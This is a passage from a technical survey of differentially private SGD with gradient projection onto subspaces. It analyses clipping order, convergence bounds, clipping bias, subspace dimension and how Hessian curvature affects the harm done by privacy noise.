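It also assumes that the batch's average clipped gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the loss. A batch is a random sample, so part of G is sampling error, and projection also removes some of that error. Bu and colleagues' formula has a separate term for sampling error. Including that term would reduce projection's relative advantage if most of the sampling error lay inside the subspace, and would change it less if most lay outside.

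Equal curvature is a stronger assumption. When curvature is unequal, noise in a high-curvature direction raises the loss more than the same amount of noise in a low-curvature one, so how much projection reduces the effect of the noise depends on which directions the subspace contains as well as how many.

### Clipping before or after projection

Clipping in the full space shortens a gradient according to its whole length, including components that the projection then removes. Suppose a per-sample gradient is (3, 4), the clipping norm is 1 and the subspace is the first axis. Clipping first gives (0.6, 0.8), and the projection keeps 0.6. Projecting first gives 3, which clipping reduces to 1. The noise is the same in both cases, but projecting first retains two-thirds more signal because the discarded component doesn't count toward the length being clipped. Zhu and Blaschko (2021), in *Improving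 Differentially Private SGD via Randomly Sparsified Gradients*, similarly observed that setting randomly chosen gradient entries to zero before clipping left the remaining entries larger after clipping.

To turn this into a condition, suppose that every per-sample gradient keeps the same share α of its energy. Each one then shrinks by a factor of √α when projected. Lowering the clipping norm from C to √α·C clips the projected gradients by the same factors as before, so the signal is the same as in the other order. The noise is proportional to the clipping norm, and its expected squared length falls from k·s² to αk·s². The expected decrease of the loss becomes α/(1 + ρR) of the noiseless one, and "project, then clip" beats full DP-SGD if

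α > (1 + ρR)/(1 + R).

In the example, the threshold is about 0.039, compared with 0.056 for the other order. This condition is also an original derivation, but part of it resembles a published result. In *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*, Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem in which projection lowers the noise both because there are fewer dimensions and because the longest projected vector is shorter. Their method condenses a private dataset into a few synthetic images whose features must match noisy averages from the real data. They compare squared errors, as Zhang does. That measure is more natural for their task, because the noisy average is a target to match and no learning rate rescales it.

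The following table shows progress per step in the example, relative to DP-SGD in the full space.

| Captured energy α | Noise, then project | Project, then clip at √α·C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (random) | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

The order matters near α = 0.05, where only the second method beats DP-SGD. At α = 0.5 it hardly matters, because the projected noise is already small and removing more of it helps little. If R were much larger, the order would also matter at higher values of α.

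Lowering C is not always necessary. If every projected gradient is still longer than C, clipping at C instead of √α·C makes both the signal and the noise larger by a factor of 1/√α, and the learning rate can absorb the difference. But if the original gradients had length at most C, keeping C calibrates the noise to a length that no projected gradient reaches. The condition for "noise, then project" then applies, even though the algorithm projects first.

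The assumption of equal shares is probably pessimistic about clipping after projection. Per-sample gradients contain components that cancel in the average, so the subspace may well hold a smaller share of an individual gradient's energy than of the batch gradient's. If each per-sample gradient keeps only a share a, the clipping norm can shrink to √a times its original value, and the condition becomes α²(1 + R) > α + aρR, which is easier to satisfy when a is smaller. But when the shares differ between examples, no single clipping norm suits them all, and clipping can also change the direction of the average.

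In *PCDP-SGD*, Sha, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders by training small convolutional networks on 10,000 private images. They computed a 100-dimensional subspace from 100 public images. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over four runs, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Noise multiplier σ (ε) | DP-SGD | Noise, then project | Project, then clip |
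|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (1.18) | 74.5% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| 14 (0.49) | 70.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| 22 (0.31) | 63.2% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| 30 (0.23) | 48.7% | 66.2% | 68.2% |

Projecting first was better at every noise level, but usually by about half a point or less. Even the largest difference, two points at σ = 30, is not much bigger than the standard deviations of the two results (1.7 and 0.9 points). The comparison with DP-SGD shows the exchange more clearly. Both projected methods do worse than DP-SGD at σ = 6 and much better at σ = 30, where R is 25 times as large for a gradient of a given length.

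The size of that margin is less certain. Sha and colleagues describe using a learning rate of 1 and a clipping norm of 0.01 for all these runs. The best learning rate for DP-SGD falls as R rises, so DP-SGD's accuracy at σ = 30 may have collapsed partly because the learning rate was too high.

### Many steps with a fixed learning rate

A single step cannot show how a whole run behaves, so Zhang also proves a convergence bound. Let L₀ be the loss when restricted training begins, L* a lower bound on the loss, T the number of steps and τ²/B a bound on the sampling variance of the batch gradient. Let bₜ be the bias that clipping introduces at step t. If the gradient of the loss cannot change faster than β per unit distance and the learning rate η is at most 1/β, then the average of E‖VVᵀ∇L(θₜ)‖² over the run is at most

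2(L₀ − L*)/(ηT) + average of E‖bₜ‖² + βη(τ²/B + k·s²).

The proof sums the inequality for the loss decrease over all steps. The intermediate losses cancel, so the total decrease is at most L₀ − L*. Dividing this bound by the number of steps gives the first term. The noise term depends on k instead of d, as in the single-step calculation.

The bound concerns only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. That part can vanish while the model is still poor, simply because the subspace offers no further way down. To cover the full gradient, Zhang divides by the captured energy averaged over the run, α_T. The noise term then becomes proportional to k/α_T, compared with d for full DP-SGD. It is smaller if

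ρ < α_T.

This is the condition under which projection improves the noise-to-signal ratio. But as Zhang notes, it leaves out the other terms. Dividing by α_T enlarges those too, including the first, which measures how slowly the loss falls.

The requirement is stricter if the learning rate η may differ between the methods. In a calculation that is not in Zhang's paper, choosing η to minimize the sum of only the first term and the noise term gives a minimum proportional to √k/α_T with projection and to √d without it. Projection then improves the bound if α_T exceeds √ρ, as long as C is unchanged and the best η stays below 1/β. The one-step condition for "noise, then project", α²(1 + R) > α + ρR, reduces to the same threshold, α² > ρ, when R is very large.

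In the example, ρ is 0.001 and √ρ is about 0.032. A subspace with α_T = 0.01 satisfies Zhang's condition by a factor of ten, yet the best achievable bound is about three times worse than without projection. If the algorithm projects first and multiplies C by √α, the condition in the noise-dominated limit is again α > ρ. Zhang's algorithm clips after restricting the gradient, so it could benefit from a lower clipping norm, but the paper's comparison assumes the same C and σ for all methods.

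Random subspaces sit exactly on the boundary α = ρ, and Zhu and Blaschko study them in detail. They prove three convergence bounds for gradient descent in which a random mask keeps a fraction ρ of the entries:

- With noise but no clipping, the mask reduces the noise by ρ, but the progress also falls by ρ. The two factors cancel in the noise term, and the rest of the bound gets worse.
- With clipping but no noise, the mask only removes signal.
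- With both, the noise term changes by a factor of ρ/κ and the remaining terms by 1/κ, where κ lies between ρ and 1. The bound can improve if the noise is large enough.

Their experiments agree with this pattern. Random masks always lowered a small network's training accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training used only noise or only clipping, but they raised it by more than four percentage points in some of the noisier settings that used both.

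Zhu and Blaschko conclude that the trade-off depends on the combination of clipping and noise, but their bound compares the methods at the same learning rate. Minimizing the bound over the learning rate separately for each method shows that a mask helps in the noise-dominated limit only if κ exceeds √ρ. This is again an original calculation, and it ignores their small terms for asymmetric gradients. If clipping rescales all gradients by a common factor, κ is about √ρ and the mask does no better than using no mask. Any gain would then have to come from clipping distorting the gradients less.

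Their results fit this reading, since random masks helped more as C increased. When most gradients are longer than C, increasing C at a fixed learning rate has the same effect as increasing the learning rate, because it lengthens the signal and the noise together. Masks may therefore have helped partly by shortening steps that were too long.

The one-step calculation also shows when a random subspace slows progress only slightly. If the algorithm projects first, progress relative to DP-SGD is ρ(1 + R)/(1 + ρR). This ratio is always below 1 but approaches 1 when ρR is large, that is, when noise dominates even after projection. In the example ρR is only 0.025, and progress falls to about a fortieth of DP-SGD's. With R = 25,000 it would be 96%. The convergence theorem of Mulrooney and colleagues for random projections is consistent with this. Their method adds noise in far fewer dimensions,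 but their bound on the squared gradient norm still grows with √d, as it does for ordinary DP-SGD.

Bounds for better subspaces replace d with k, but in different ways. Zhou and colleagues, who add noise before projecting, obtain an error of order k/(Nε) for non-convex losses, where N is the number of private examples, plus a term for errors in the estimated subspace. The corresponding error for DP-SGD is of order √d/(Nε). For a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000, so a subspace of 1,000 dimensions would bring no improvement. Sha and colleagues derive a dependence on √k for large clipping norms, which would reduce the √d term in this example by a factor of about 32. Both results are upper bounds with constants omitted, so the difference between them may come from the proofs rather than the algorithms.

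Captured energy can also change during a run. If V is fixed and the curvature is equal in all directions, training shrinks the gradient inside the subspace and leaves the residual unchanged. Suppose α starts at 0.5 and the part of the gradient inside the subspace shrinks to a tenth of its length. Then α falls to about 0.01. The total gradient is also shorter, so R doubles to about 50, and the thresholds move to 0.043 and 0.021. Both orders now make less progress than full DP-SGD would, even though the subspace began with a twelvefold advantage, so a method has to refresh the subspace or return to the full space.

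### Clipping bias

The one-step conditions assume that clipping shortens every gradient by the same factor, which a higher learning rate can reverse. Actual clipping shortens long gradients more than short ones, so it can change the direction of the average gradient. The difference between the average with and without clipping is the *clipping bias*.

Projecting before clipping can remove some of the distortion that clipping causes. Suppose a batch contains four gradients of (−1, 0), one of (3, 4) and one of (3, −4). The average is (1/3, 0), which lies entirely on the first axis, so a projection onto that axis has α = 1. With C = 3, clipping in the full space leaves the four short gradients unchanged and shortens the two long ones to (1.8, 2.4) and (1.8, −2.4). The average becomes (−0.07, 0), and the update moves the model in the wrong direction. If the algorithm projects onto the first axis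 before clipping, the long gradients become (3, 0) and clipping does not change them, so the average stays at (1/3, 0).

The vertical components cancel in the average, so they add nothing to the signal, but they still count toward each gradient's length when clipping is done in the full space. The example also shows why projection can keep a different share of the batch gradient's energy than of the individual gradients' energy. Here projection keeps all of the batch gradient's energy but only 36% of the energy in the two long gradients.

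Zhang bounds the clipping bias by the average excess length of the projected gradients, where a gradient's excess is the amount by which its length exceeds C, or zero if it does not. When C = 1, a gradient of length 2 has an excess of 1. If projection keeps half of its squared length, its length falls to 1.41 and its excess to 0.41. But if C is also lowered to 0.71 to reduce the noise, the excess is 0.71, which is half the gradient's length, as it was before projection. An algorithm can use the shorter gradients to reduce clipping or noise, but if it takes the full reduction in one, it gets no reduction in the other.

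Bias matters more in long runs. In Zhang's bound, with a learning rate proportional to 1/√T and a fixed σ, the other three terms shrink as the number of steps grows. The clipping term does not. Jiang and colleagues find the same behaviour in their bound for random projections and non-convex losses, where the clipping bias eventually outweighs the errors from privacy noise and projection. (For a fixed privacy guarantee, σ² has to rise roughly in proportion to T, so the noise term need not shrink either.)

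Sha and colleagues argue that projection also reduces the harm from clipping by making the gradients more symmetric. If per-sample gradients scatter evenly around their mean, the distortions from clipping largely cancel. In their theorem, the error from clipping depends on the variance of the gradients along k directions instead of all d. They also plotted gradients of a small network on CIFAR-10, reduced to two dimensions by random matrices, and the projected gradients looked more concentrated and symmetric. The plot covers one network at one setting, so it supports their explanation but does not measure how much the added symmetry improves accuracy.

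The potential gain from projection depends on the task. Bu and colleagues trained image and language models with clipping but no noise and found almost the same convergence as without clipping. They identify noise as the main cause of lost accuracy when a model trains from scratch, and clipping as the main cause in fine-tuning. Reducing clipping bias might therefore matter more in fine-tuning, even though reducing noise matters less there.

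### Choosing the number of dimensions

A larger subspace captures more of the gradient but also admits more noise, so the best k depends on how quickly α grows with k. The table below continues the example with made-up but plausible values of α. In these values, the first thousand directions capture a larger share of the gradient than any later tenfold increase in k adds. Progress is again relative to full DP-SGD.

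| Dimensions k | Captured energy α | Noise, then project | Project, then clip at √α·C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Progress changes little between 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions, so k does not have to be chosen exactly. Too many or too few dimensions can still lose much of the gain.

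Calculus gives a rule for the next direction to add. For "noise, then project", a direction is worth adding if the squared component of G along it exceeds

s² · α/(α + 2ρR).

When little noise remains after projection, this is close to s², the variance of the noise in one coordinate. Zhang's squared-error criterion leads to the same rule, since dropping a direction removes s² from the error and adds the square of the gradient's component in that direction. The criterion can therefore guide the choice of k when little noise remains, though it is an unreliable test of whether to project at all. In the example with k = 1,000 and α = 0.5, the next direction has to hold about 0.002% of the gradient's energy to be worth including, while the first thousand hold 0.05% each on average.

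The rule depends on s²/‖G‖², so the best subspace dimension k is smaller under stronger privacy and larger with larger batches. It tends to fall during training as the gradient shrinks, unless the gradient also spreads over more directions.

Applying the rule exactly would require the private gradient, so in practice k has to be tuned. Mulrooney and colleagues varied each layer's projection dimension from 4 to 256 while fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters. Accuracy fell significantly at the larger values, and they recommend fewer than 16 dimensions. This is the opposite of what the one-step calculation predicts for random subspaces, where progress rises with k if the learning rate is optimal. Mulrooney and colleagues suspect that the extra variance from random projection interacts with the growing total noise. Their method also uses Adam, an optimizer that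 rescales each coordinate by its recent gradients, so a calculation for plain gradient steps may not apply.

Zheng and colleagues report another result that dimension alone cannot explain. Their image features have 2,048 dimensions, and they find the subspace by principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Even when they kept all 2,048 dimensions, accuracy was substantially higher than without the projection step. They attribute this to high-variance components being concentrated in fewer coordinates. But a pure rotation changes neither the lengths of vectors nor the distribution of noise that is equal in all directions, so it cannot improve the overall signal-to-noise ratio. Some of the gain probably comes from another part of the procedure, perhaps the mean subtraction that usually accompanies principal component analysis.

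The choice of k also affects how large the batches should be. For a fixed total number of processed examples, Bu and colleagues derive a batch size beyond which further increases waste data, because the extra progress per step no longer makes up for taking fewer steps. With equal curvature and a fixed σ, this is the batch size at which the noise and the signal have the same squared length, which is 5,000 in the example. Inside a subspace with k = 1,000 and α = 0.5, the same formula gives about 220. Projecting onto a good subspace could therefore replace some of the very large batches that private training otherwise needs.

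## Whether gradients concentrate in few directions, and where noise does harm

Projection helps only if a small subspace captures much of the gradient, so whether real networks meet the previous section's conditions depends on how large α is. Measurements on image and language models often find a large α. However, training does not always make progress in the directions that hold most of the gradient's energy. The conditions also assume equal curvature, which makes noise equally harmful in every direction, but much of the noise that projection removes may have done little harm.

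### How much energy a few directions hold

The Hessian H is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The slope of the loss changes quickly along a sharp direction, which has a large eigenvalue, and barely changes along a flat direction, which has an eigenvalue near zero.

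In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the fraction α of the gradient's energy that lies in the sharpest directions. They counted as many directions as the task had classes, which was ten in each case. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits), and a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For all three networks, α started small and rose to nearly 1 early in training. The MNIST network has about 90,000 parameters, so almost the whole gradient lay in about 0.01% of the directions.

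After roughly 100 steps, the ten directions also continued to span much the same subspace, while the subspace of the next ten soon changed. The number of dominant directions depends more on the labels than on the images. When Gur-Ari and colleagues labelled the digits only as odd or even, just two large eigenvalues remained.

Private methods usually look for a subspace in the gradients because the Hessian takes a lot of computation. They use the second-moment matrix (1/B)Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the per-sample gradients are largest in mean square. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) found that the top ten directions of this matrix almost coincide with those of the Hessian, although the eigenvalues differ considerably. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) relates the leading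 subspaces in a similar way and bounds how fast they can move. The bound depends on how strongly the Hessian maps the gradient out of the subspace, an effect that is weak when the loss is nearly flat in the other directions.

Zhou and colleagues plotted the 500 largest eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix for a network with roughly 130,000 parameters on MNIST, under ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and under DP-SGD with σ = 1 and σ = 2. They conclude that the gradients stay in a low-dimensional subspace in private training too. But the plot leaves out the smaller eigenvalues, which are numerous and can add up to a considerable share of the energy.

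Other papers summarize a spectrum by its *stable rank*. For a matrix with singular values a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ …, the stable rank is

(a₁² + a₂² + …) / a₁².

If the rows of the matrix are per-sample gradients, the squared singular value aⱼ² is the sum of their squared components along the jth principal direction. With squared singular values of 50, 25, 15 and 10, the stable rank is 100/50 = 2. Unlike the ordinary rank, which is 4 here, the stable rank hardly changes when tiny singular values are added.

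Yu and colleagues computed the stable rank of the per-sample gradients of ResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10. They computed it separately for the input layer (432 parameters), the first stage (13,824) and the final linear layer (640). The stable rank stayed small throughout training, and the axis of the plot that shows it runs to about 20.

A low stable rank is limited evidence that gradients concentrate in a few directions, because it describes only the leading direction. A stable rank of 10 means that this direction holds a tenth of the energy. If the other nine tenths were spread evenly over a million directions, the stable rank would still be 10, but the ten leading directions together would hold barely more than 10% of the energy.

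In the same paper, Yu and colleagues measured this more directly by projecting the average gradient of ResNet20 onto subspaces of 500 to 2,000 dimensions computed from public images. Judging by the scale of their plot, the residual was at most about 35% as long as the gradient, so α was at least about 1 − 0.35², or 0.88. The residual per-sample gradients had a stable rank about ten times that of the originals, so a second small subspace would capture little of what the first one missed.

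For larger models, *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the batch gradient of a weight matrix, viewed as a matrix of the same shape, can have a low stable rank throughout training. This held in parts of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled by sentiment), and in parts of a wide residual network with 1.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10. This is a different kind of concentration, between the rows and columns of one layer's gradient. A gradient of rank 8 for a 768-by-768 weight matrix needs about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000 if the row and column directions are known. The architecture causes part of this effect, because the gradient of one example in a simple fully connected layer always has rank one.

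A subspace can also consist of individual parameters. Zhang averaged each parameter's squared gradient over non-private batches and found that the top 10% of parameters held 86.4% of the energy. Ranking by size always produces some concentration. If the entries of a single gradient were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the largest 10% would still hold 44% of its energy. Averaging over many batches would push that figure towards 10%, so 86.4% reflects lasting differences between parameters. Under the equal-curvature conditions, with R = 25 as in the earlier example, α = 0.864 and ρ = 0.1 would give about six times DP-SGD's progress per step. A private method would do somewhat worse because it cannot rank parameters by their exact gradients.

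### Averages and single examples

Gur-Ari and colleagues computed the gradient on the whole training set, so their α describes an average gradient, while the spectra of Zhou and colleagues and the stable ranks for ResNet20 describe the gradients of single examples. A subspace can capture much of one kind of gradient and little of the other. Both matter, because the share of single-example gradients that the subspace captures limits how far the clipping norm can be lowered.

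Suppose that 1% of each per-sample gradient's energy is in a part common to all examples, which lies in a few directions, and the other 99% is in a random part scattered over very many directions. A subspace that contains the common directions captures about 1% of a single gradient's energy. Averaging over 1,000 examples leaves the common part unchanged and divides the energy of the random part by 1,000. The same subspace then captures 91% of the batch gradient's energy.

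The reverse happens when per-sample gradients lie mostly along one direction but cancel along it. If half of the batch has the gradient (3, 1) and the other half has (−3, 1), the first axis holds 90% of the per-sample energy, but the average is (0, 1). Projecting onto the leading direction of the second-moment matrix would discard the entire signal. Such cancellation becomes more common as training proceeds, because at a minimum of the loss the average gradient is zero while the per-sample gradients usually are not.

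### Gradient energy without progress

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen mostly inside the sharp subspace. A small gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so if α is near 1, a step that uses only the part of the gradient inside the subspace should lower it by almost as much. They added that such steps might change the curvature or the subspace, and left this to further study.

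In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST-2. Once the sharp subspace held about 90% of the gradient's energy, they confined each update to that subspace, which they recomputed at every step. The loss stopped falling and, in the long run, slowly rose. In other runs, they removed the sharp subspace from each update and kept only the small remainder, and the loss fell as it did in ordinary training. The convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy at the switch and the transformer 69%, so their loss did not stop falling because they had finished learning.

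The alignment between the gradient and the sharp subspace came mainly from noise. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from small random batches to the full dataset, the share of the gradient in the sharp subspace dropped almost to zero, and it returned as soon as they switched back. The parameters followed nearly the same path with small batches and with the full dataset. Adding Gaussian noise to full-batch training also increased the alignment.

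Their two-parameter example shows how this can happen. The loss is ½(1000x² + y²), which curves steeply in x and gently in y. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so the x component accounts for 99.75% of its squared norm. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss there, while y contributes 0.125, so most of the possible improvement is along y, even though the gradient in that direction is small.

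In general, moving along a direction with gradient component g and curvature λ can reduce the loss by a total of g²/(2λ). Captured energy depends on g² but not on λ, so it gives sharp directions too much weight. Noise makes this worse because each step pushes the parameters slightly uphill along the sharp directions, and the next gradient points back down. If an algorithm is confined to x, its updates go toward undoing earlier noise while y does not change.

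DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise of the same strength in every direction, much as Song and colleagues did in their full-batch runs. A high α measured during a private run may therefore partly reflect the parameters' response to the privacy noise. Training confined to ten sharp directions with α near 1 made no progress in these experiments, although those directions would look almost ideal under the one-step conditions.

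The sharp directions are still useful. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) repeated the comparison on small networks and also trained without the sharp subspace from the first step. At a learning rate of 0.01, a convolutional network trained without the ten sharpest directions reached about 54% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 55% for ordinary SGD. At larger learning rates, training without the sharp directions often became unstable. Without them, the curvature rose steadily throughout training, whereas under ordinary SGD it levelled off, so Zakarin and Singh suggest that updates in the sharp subspace help limit the curvature. They also varied the weights on the sharp and flat parts of the update. More weight on the flat part lowered the training loss, but the best test accuracy came from settings with relatively more weight on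 the sharp part.

Other small subspaces support learning. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) derives subspaces from how a network's final parameters depend on its initial ones. Training inside such a subspace of about 750 or 1,000 dimensions gave nearly the same test loss as unrestricted training, while training in the large remaining subspace made no progress. Song and colleagues' result therefore applies only to the few sharpest directions. Methods that project private gradients often use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they can include flatter directions where the loss can still fall.

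### What noise costs in each direction

A second-order expansion of the loss, which Song and colleagues use to analyse SGD, also gives the cost of the privacy noise. Write the update as −η(G + ζ), where ζ is the noise in the averaged gradient, with standard deviation s in each coordinate. The terms that are linear in ζ average to zero, and the noise raises the expected loss by

½η² · E[ζᵀHζ] = ½η²s² · tr(H),

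where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A direction with curvature λ contributes ½η²s²λ, so noise in an exactly flat direction costs nothing. In the two-parameter valley, dropping y would remove half of the noise energy but only a thousandth of its cost, because the curvatures are 1,000 and 1.

This is the cost of a single step. Over many steps, noise accumulates in a flat direction because there is almost no slope to pull the parameters back. For a quadratic loss and a constant learning rate well below 1/λ, the expected cost in one direction after T steps is about

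(ηs²/4) · (1 − e^(−2ηλT)).

The extra loss from noise is at first proportional to λ, as in the one-step formula, but it eventually levels off at ηs²/4 whatever the curvature. With the learning rate of 0.0001 that Song and colleagues used for the valley, levelling off takes a handful of steps along x and several thousand along y. Noise in a nearly flat direction therefore adds little loss only while the run is short compared with 1/(2ηλ) steps. In longer runs, the number of noisy directions matters again unless the learning rate falls.

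Zakarin and Singh report that the sharp subspace holds most of the "curvature energy", the sum of the *squared* eigenvalues. Squaring gives large eigenvalues extra weight, so the sharp directions of a real network could still hold little of the trace. For example, if ten directions had curvature 10 and 100,000 had curvature 0.01, the ten would hold 99% of the curvature energy but only 9% of the trace. Noise in the 100,000 flat directions would then do most of the harm.

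### Error bounds with and without the dimension

In the worst case, every direction matters. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) recount in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, that for convex losses on a bounded set of parameters, the best achievable error of any private algorithm can be of order

C·W·√(d · ln(1/δ)) / (Nε).

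Here the error is how far the training loss exceeds its minimum, C bounds the length of the per-sample gradients, and W is the diameter of the parameter set. For some problems, no private algorithm can do better, whether or not it projects. There, a hundred times as many parameters would require ten times as many examples for the same error.

The bounded set is part of the difficulty. When a noisy update moves the parameters outside the set, the algorithm has to bring them back, which can shrink the useful part of the update as well as the noise. Suppose the set is a ball of radius 1, and an update moves the parameters from its center by 1 in a useful direction and 10 in useless ones. Pulling them back to the edge of the ball reduces the useful part to about 0.1. Noise can therefore do harm even in directions where the loss is flat. Neural networks normally train without such a boundary.

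Without the boundary, DP-SGD can avoid the dependence on d without projecting. The clearest case is a generalized linear model, such as logistic regression, whose loss depends on the parameters θ only through the product θᵀx with each example's features x. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its x, so all the gradients lie in the space that the data span. If that space has r dimensions, noise at right angles to the space cannot change any prediction on the training data. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Song, Steinke, Thakkar and Thakurta in which √r replaces √d in the bound. With a million parameters and data of rank 100, the bound falls by a factor of 100, and DP-SGD does not have to identify those 100 dimensions.

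Li and colleagues extend this to gradients that reach into every direction but are small in most of them. They call their condition *restricted Lipschitz continuity*. For every k there must be a k-dimensional subspace such that, at all parameter values, the part of the gradient outside it has length at most cₖ. The coefficients start at c₀, the bound for the full gradient, and fall to zero at k = d. If cₖ ≤ c₀ · k^(−γ) for some γ above ½, and the loss is convex, DP-SGD with suitable settings has an error of order

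c₀·W·(√ln(1/δ) / (εN))^(2γ/(1+2γ)),

where W is now a bound on the distance from the starting point to the minimum. The dimension d has disappeared. The exponent is ⅔ for γ = 1 and approaches 1 as γ grows, so faster decay gives a smaller error when N is large. But the theorem requires a number of steps of order N² + d(ln d)², so a large model still costs more computation.

The proof divides parameter space into blocks of directions, each twice the size of the last. In a block of m directions, noise can move the parameters a distance proportional to √m, while the gradient is at most of order m^(−γ). The product of the two bounds the harm from noise in that block, and it shrinks from block to block when γ exceeds ½. Splitting the space into just one small subspace and the remainder would fail, because noise can move the parameters a distance of order √d in the remainder.

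In a synthetic test with 10,000 examples and ε = 2, Li and colleagues used DP-SGD to estimate a weighted median in up to 2,000 dimensions. The error grew with the dimension when the weights were equal, but stayed almost constant when they fell as 1/√k or 1/k. By the paper's formula, these decreasing weights correspond to γ = ¼ and γ = ½. Neither value satisfies the theorem's condition, so the error can be insensitive to the dimension under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

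In their second experiment, they privately fine-tuned about seven million parameters of the language model DistilRoBERTa on SST-2 with ε = 8 and reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They then collected 2,000 average clipped gradients from a longer run, before adding noise, and computed their principal components. The singular values fell roughly as k^(−0.6) over the first 1,000 directions. According to this fit, the first ten directions hold about 57% of the energy in that range and the first 100 about 83%. The stable rank is about 4, but the four leading directions hold less than half the energy.

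Finally, Li and colleagues repeated the private training with the signal confined to the first 10, 20 or 100 directions but with noise still added to all seven million. This was a diagnostic test and not a private method, since the directions came from unprotected gradients. With 100 directions, accuracy matched the original run, so the signal outside them was not needed. DP-SGD was only about two points less accurate than non-private training on this task, and clipping may account for some of that gap. Removing the noise outside those directions by projection could therefore recover at most those two points.

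The experiment agrees with the theory less closely than the exponent 0.6 might suggest, because that exponent describes single directions, while γ describes the whole residual outside the first k. In the same fit, the residual falls from about 66% of a typical gradient's length at k = 10 to 41% at k = 100, but a γ above ½ would require it to shrink by more than a factor of three. Fine-tuning a neural network is also not a convex problem, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully validate the condition.

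Li and colleagues cite concurrent work that connects these bounds to the curvature argument. In that work, Ma, Marinov and Zhang replace the dependence on d with dependence on the trace of the Hessian, assuming that the trace stays bounded.

### The saving from projection under unequal curvature

The one-step conditions can now take curvature into account. For "noise, then project", let G_V = VVᵀG be the projected gradient. With the best learning rate for each method, the expected decrease of the loss is

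- ‖G‖⁴ / (2(GᵀHG + s²·tr(H))) for full DP-SGD,
- α²‖G‖⁴ / (2(G_VᵀHG_V + s²·tr(VᵀHV))) with projection.

Projection reduces the noise term from tr(H) to tr(VᵀHV), the trace inside the subspace. If curvature is equal in all directions, the term falls to k/d of its original value. If the subspace contains the sharpest directions, the term can stay close to its original value, because the discarded noise was nearly harmless.

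The table below uses the earlier example, with a million parameters, k = 1,000 and R = 25. The curvature is 10 in each direction inside the subspace and takes three different values outside it. Each entry is the progress per step relative to full DP-SGD.

| Captured energy α | Outside curvature 10 (equal) | Outside curvature 1 | Outside curvature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
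| 0.95 | 24.1 | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 3.4 | 1.00 |

In all nine cases, projection removes 99.9% of the noise energy. With an outside curvature of 1, it still helps, but the gain at α = 0.5 falls from twelvefold to 1.5-fold. With an outside curvature of 0.001, projection removes only 9% of the harm done by noise and can hardly improve on DP-SGD even if it captures the entire gradient. At α = 0.5, it makes a quarter of DP-SGD's progress, because it discards half of the gradient's energy in directions where large steps do almost no harm.

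Projection can regain part of its advantage over a long run. In the last column, at α = 0.5, the best learning rate for DP-SGD is about 0.19, so noise in the flat directions keeps accumulating for thousands of steps. The resulting increase in loss reaches about 4% of its eventual size after 100 steps and about 98% after 10,000. By then the noise would have raised the loss by about 0.047, which is roughly as much as the first dozen steps reduce it. Removing this noise therefore helps short fine-tuning runs less than long runs at a constant learning rate.

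Even with a large α and a small k/d, predicting a gain therefore requires knowing the trace of the Hessian inside and outside the subspace. None of the measurements of gradient concentration above include this trace.

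## Subspaces computed from public data

The simplest way to get a subspace is to compute a basis V from the gradients of public examples, because this uses none of the privacy budget. The private gradients will not lie entirely in this subspace, so the algorithm also needs a rule for the residual gradient, the part outside it. Projected DP-SGD discards the residual, while Gradient Embedding Perturbation keeps it but adds more noise.

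### Projected DP-SGD and its error bound

In the method of Zhou and colleagues, each step runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of each of the m public examples at the current parameters.
2. Find the k leading eigenvectors of the public second-moment matrix (1/m)Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ. These form V.
3. Compute the noisy average of the private gradients in all d dimensions, as in DP-SGD.
4. Multiply the result by VVᵀ and update the parameters.

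Since m gradients span at most m dimensions, k cannot usefully exceed the number of public examples.

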